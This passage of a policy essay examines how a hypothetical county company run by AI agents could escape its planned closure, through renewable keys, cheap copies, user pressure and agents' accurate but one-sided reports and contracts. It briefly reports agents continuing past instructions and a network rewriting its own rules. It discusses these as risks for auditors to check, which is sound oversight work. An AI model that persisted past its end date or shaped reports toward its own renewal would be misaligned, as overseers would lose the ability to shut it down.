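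This is inference, and it assumes that the saved parts still work. The county does not own the AI model. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept them available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A council that changed its mind in 2030 might find that the model its agents used in 2028 was no longer available, and would then have to test a replacement on building permits before trusting it.

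Closure is also less final when reopening is easy. A body that has lost its staff, offices and budget needs considerable political support to come back, but a later council could restart the permit company from a saved copy with an order to the IT office, perhaps without the debate that a new agency would bring.

### The people who issue the next key

Whoever decides whether the agents get new keys after 31 December 2028 is the renewing party, whatever the charter says. In most organisations the IT office issues keys. An official there could change the year in a settings file, which takes less effort than writing the seven-sentence notice with which Donald Trump renewed the emergency over Iran, and people outside the office might not notice. An end date that takes effect automatically may therefore still be removed without a vote.

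The county could have someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a state auditor, run the server that issues the keys and renew them only after a recorded vote of the council. As with a Texas agency, the company would then close at each deadline unless the council voted to keep it. This would hardly bind the council, which could still vote for renewal, but it would bind the agents much more tightly than a statute binds an agency's staff, because the agents could not keep working in the hope of a late renewal.

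The council could get round the auditor by letting the company close and creating another. The credentials that the Singapore Consensus recommends would prevent an agent from handing its authority to a successor, but they would not stop the county from giving new authority to an identical agent. Texas had to transfer its lottery commission's staff to another department, whereas the council could probably copy the permit company's software in an afternoon. The old company would be listed as abolished, although the same agents would still be deciding the same permits under a different company number.

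If the county had hired a private firm to run the company instead of owning it, the firm would have an additional reason to continue, because it would earn a fee for every extra year, like the manager of a private equity fund that has passed its term.

Agents have also sometimes carried on past their instructions, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An expiry date on the keys helps because it does not depend on the agents' cooperation, but it does not protect against people who want the agents to continue.

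### How the county comes to need it

The permit company can become hard to close even if nobody lobbies to keep it open. In its first six months, the agents clear 6,000 old applications, leaving 18,000. Because the agents are so fast, the county moves 40% of its permit staff to other work and gives the company the 400 new applications a month that those staff used to handle. The agents still decide 1,000 applications a month, but now only 600 come from the backlog. Over the remaining 18 months they clear 10,800 more old applications, leaving 7,200 on the end date.

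Closing on time would strand those 7,200 applicants. The county would also fall behind by another 400 applications every month until it rebuilt its staff. The county made itself dependent on the agents, which did everything it asked.

Limiting the keys to applications filed before 1 January 2027 could prevent this. The county could not then send the company new applications without changing the keys, and the decision on whether to do so would come up in the sixth month instead of the twenty-fourth. A limit of 24,000 decisions would not help, because the agents would reach it by the end date whichever applications they handled.

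Low running costs make it even harder to argue for closure. If the company costs $360,000 a year and replacing it would take ten staff at $90,000 each, or $900,000, renewal appears to save $540,000 a year. A body that costs little may also never get a serious review. The average federal advisory committee cost about $360,000 in 2015, and departments rarely treated that as a reason to close one.

The café in Stockholm suggests that agents are not always cheap, because its model fees are high compared with its takings. But those takings are tiny, so the café is a poor guide to what a busy permit office would cost. The $360,000 is an assumption, and a county would have to measure the real figure.

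The best evidence of pressure from users comes from a product, OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did, so the protests delayed its removal by about six months.

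By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, although with hundreds of millions of users that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since made the personalities of newer models more adjustable. On the company's own account, it could close the old service once most users had moved to a replacement they accepted. Even the final retirement was partial, because developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software after it left ChatGPT.

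Users knew of no end date for GPT-4o before it first disappeared, and subscribers could cancel their payments. The permit company's applicants would know its end date two years ahead and would have no subscription to cancel, but they could complain to councillors at the time of the vote. OpenAI reversed its decision within weeks for a minority of its customers, so a council facing thousands of people who had waited about two years for a permit would probably do the same.

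### Reports that all favour renewal

Large organisations can drift towards continuing without planning to, because each part reports on what it does well. A company of agents might do this too. Suppose the permit company has five agents with separate jobs. One reports an impressive number of permits decided each month. Another correctly forecasts that the backlog will grow after December 2028. A third records complaints and lists the closure as the largest risk to applicants. All three reports would be accurate, but a councillor who read them would find only reasons to renew.

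A fourth agent buys services as cheaply as it can. Software for checking building plans costs $10,000 a month on a rolling contract or $8,000 a month on a three-year one, so the agent signs for three years. Over the company's 24 months, the rolling contract would have cost $240,000. The three-year contract costs $288,000 because it includes a year after the company closes. On the end date the company still owes $96,000 for that year, which counts as a cost of closing. An agent told to minimise the total cost, including anything still owed after the end date, would have chosen the rolling contract.

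In the autumn of 2028, the fifth agent, whose job is to keep applicants informed, emails the thousands of people still waiting to tell them that the service will end. Early state sunset hearings usually drew small audiences, but the permit company's applicants could fill the council's inbox within a day with requests to keep the service, even though no agent had asked them to write.

None of these agents wants power or has done anything wrong. The pattern is an inference from how the tasks fit together, since no published study has tested whether groups of agents produce reports or contracts that favour their own renewal.

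The nearest real case is much smaller. At one of Skyfall's businesses, a growth agent gave a website update to an engineering agent, which sent it back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. The network eventually rewrote its own rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disputes, according to Stanciuc. The episode shows only that agents following their assigned roles can produce a result nobody intended. But a network that can change its own rules might, for equally sensible reasons, change one meant to help it close.

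Human agencies produce one-sided evidence too. A Texas agency begins its sunset review by evaluating itself, and the commission's staff then spend months checking that evaluation. The permit company would need a similar check, which could be easier because the county can record every action its agents take and an auditor can search the whole record. The auditor would also have to rerun some of the agents' tasks with a different instruction, such as asking what it would take to do without the company by December 2028. The county could run that exercise in the first six months, while it still had all its permit staff.
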